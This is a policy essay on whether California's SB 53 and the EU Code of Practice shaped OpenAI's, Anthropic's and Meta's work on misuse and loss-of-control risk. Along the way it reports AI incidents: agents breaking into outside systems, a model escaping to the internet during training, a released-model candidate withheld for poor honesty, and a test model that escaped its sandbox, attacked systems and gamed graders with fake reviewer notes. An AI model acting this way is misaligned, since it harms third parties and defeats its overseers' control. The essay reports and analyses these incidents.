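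Writing tiers takes far less effort than acting on them. When OpenAI announced its new framework, it called the older *Preparedness Framework* the "foundation" of its approach and said the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. A small group of lawyers and policy staff could have done most of that without changing what researchers worked on.

The public evidence about staff is mixed. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, though OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. People leave for many reasons, and OpenAI may have replaced them. Still, the new tiers alone don't show that they led to more work on loss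 of control.

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its compliance framework for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law clearly caused Anthropic to write the document, but Anthropic says much of the content reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", which suggests the law added little to those practices.

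Cyber offence may be an exception. Henry Papadatos argued in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lacked comprehensive risk management for cyber offence. The compliance framework does cover this risk. If the laws prompted this change, they filled a gap on misuse at Anthropic and one on loss of control at OpenAI, as equal duties would at companies with different gaps.

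Meta could provide a better test than either. Papadatos wrote that Meta's framework at the time left out loss of control. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so if a later version added loss of control, that would suggest SB 53 or the AI Act itself prompted the change, unless Meta had an incident of its own first.

### The pauses and the withheld model

OpenAI stopped work in stages after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It says it first halted its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested behaviour on smaller ones. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, many Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment projects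 due to move first.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. The estimate is for research and testing, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5% that Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers add to the cost of serving some models. Still, OpenAI was spending heavily on loss-of-control risk within weeks of an incident.

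OpenAI paused training again in September after a model it was training got onto the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* calls this the second pause in three months and reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI says it accepted losing competitive ground by pausing, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

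In the same month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on honesty and on asking permission before acting. In a November account of its safeguards, OpenAI cited this decision and the training pauses as examples of taking more time "to meet our safety standards".

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, after Claude models got into real computer systems. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks. This training pause became public on 31 August, and Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal one. Most of the training had resumed by then, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*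 (2026) also reported, but Anthropic was keeping some environments closed until people could review them or a better classifier was ready.

Some of Anthropic's largest changes came before the incidents. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model that had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with caveats to earn a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to safeguards and security.

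This work was mostly about loss of control, but it may reduce misuse risk too. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, to see what effect such environments could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It would also give advice on making bioweapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

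### Whether the law required any of this

SB 53 probably did not require the training pauses. It requires a developer to follow its own framework, and OpenAI's framework mainly covers released models and covers internal models only "in some cases".

OpenAI's own lobbying supports this reading. Three days after announcing the August pause, it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring during model training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI probably would not have asked for these duties if it thought SB 53 already imposed them, so the practice came before the proposed rule. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control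 systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a rule might be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals by raising their costs.

The Code is a more plausible source of a duty to pause. Its Measure 4.2 lets a signatory continue developing a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. If OpenAI or Anthropic had decided in August that the risks were unacceptable, it would have had to stop or add safeguards to keep its commitment. Neither company has said it did. The Code also sets no minimum length for a pause, so a company could have complied by fixing the problem in two days.

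SB 53 could well have required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had concluded that the model's remaining risk was unacceptable and released it anyway without more safeguards, it would have broken its governance framework and therefore the law. But the phrase "our safety standards" could equally refer to the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* or to a general sense that the model wasn't ready.

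EU enforcement, which began on 2 August, is unlikely to have started the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, though it may have made them longer or more thorough. OpenAI says it began stopping work immediately after the July incident, and Anthropic had overhauled its training environments in April. Enforcement did give both companies a new reason to be careful in August. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code.

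### Other reasons for the shift

The 2026 incidents explain the timing and content of the changes better than any law does. OpenAI's agents escaped through weak isolation, which OpenAI then strengthened. Anthropic wrote rules for outside testers after its models reached the internet through a badly configured test. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records.

Customers probably push developers in the same direction. A business that lets an agent work on its files wants it to report accurately what it did and to stop when told. This is partly why Sam Altman could describe withholding GPT-6.1 Astra as an ordinary product decision. Customers have much less reason to pay for a bioweapons filter, because it protects other people and sometimes blocks legitimate work. As developers sell more agents, commercial pressure should therefore favour some loss-of-control work, mainly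 on faults that customers would notice.

The threat of lawsuits may also have influenced OpenAI. Two weeks before it announced its pause, several state attorneys general sent a letter on 4 August demanding that it stop the tests behind the breach. OpenAI had almost certainly begun to restrict those models by then, but the letter gave it a reason not to restart too soon. If the threat did influence OpenAI, consumer protection law had some effect on loss-of-control work, even though SB 53 did not.

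Government interest in weapons and hacking, by contrast, encourages developers to put more effort into misuse. OpenAI says it uses feedback from the US government, among others, to decide which risks matter, and that it will consult national security specialists on nuclear and radiological threats. Governments have decades of experience with those threats and very little with models that resist control, so their advice will tend to be more useful on misuse. Britain's AISI is a partial exception because it tests for both misuse and loss of control.

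### Do the rules favour misuse, help loss of control, or change little?

No prominent commentator argues that these particular laws pull developers' effort toward preventing misuse. Stein-Perlman comes closest, writing that developers largely know how to prevent misuse through their own servers, while their misalignment plans were "weak/vague enough that companies will claim to be in compliance" even if they were being unsafe. He was discussing voluntary policies, but SB 53 makes a developer's own framework a legal duty, so the same weakness could carry over into law.

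The timing so far mostly counts against this argument. The big push on biological misuse came before SB 53 and a year before EU enforcement, while the largest known shifts after SB 53 took effect were toward loss of control. A slower effect is still possible. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic saw that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so brought very burdensome duties. The same incentive exists under a law, and a developer can act on it more easily when the threshold is vague. If loss-of-control thresholds stay vaguer than CBRN thresholds, developers may avoid more of the duties on loss of control. A few months of enforcement is too short to show this.

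Papadatos took nearly the opposite view. He expected the Code to widen the set of risks that companies examine, because no company's framework then fully covered all four. OpenAI's new tiers are the best evidence that he was right, though they may have changed documents more than research. But he read the Code as not covering models that a company trains and uses only for its own research, which he considered a crucial gap for loss of control. Much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work in 2026 concerned unreleased models, where the EU rules are weakest or least certain.

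Anthropic has argued most clearly that the laws mostly write down existing practice. It praised SB 53 for formalising practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Legislative staff said the bill took a "very light-touch approach" (California State Assembly). Critics of SB 53 largely agree about its effect but consider it a fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites the warning in California's expert report that transparency alone is insufficient.

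SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53 that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required shutdown controls and banned the release of unreasonably risky models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Under that bill, the state as well as OpenAI might have had a say in whether GPT-6.1 Astra was released.

This view fits most of the sequence, apart from OpenAI's tiers and perhaps Anthropic's cyber section. But a list of changes cannot show whether a law stopped a company from cutting back, because then nothing changes. Anthropic claimed that one benefit of SB 53 is preventing companies from quietly cutting back.

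Developers have weakened their commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it consider releasing a riskier model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic cited competition when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 did not prevent that rewrite because the policy was voluntary. The law would also have let Anthropic change its binding compliance framework, as long as it published a justification.

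OpenAI's governance framework, which does bind the company under SB 53, has no exception based on what rivals release. OpenAI could still argue that a rival's release had made its own model's added risk acceptable, but it would have to document that reasoning. If OpenAI keeps its safeguards after a competitor drops theirs, SB 53 may be part of the reason, but no new policy or announcement will show it.
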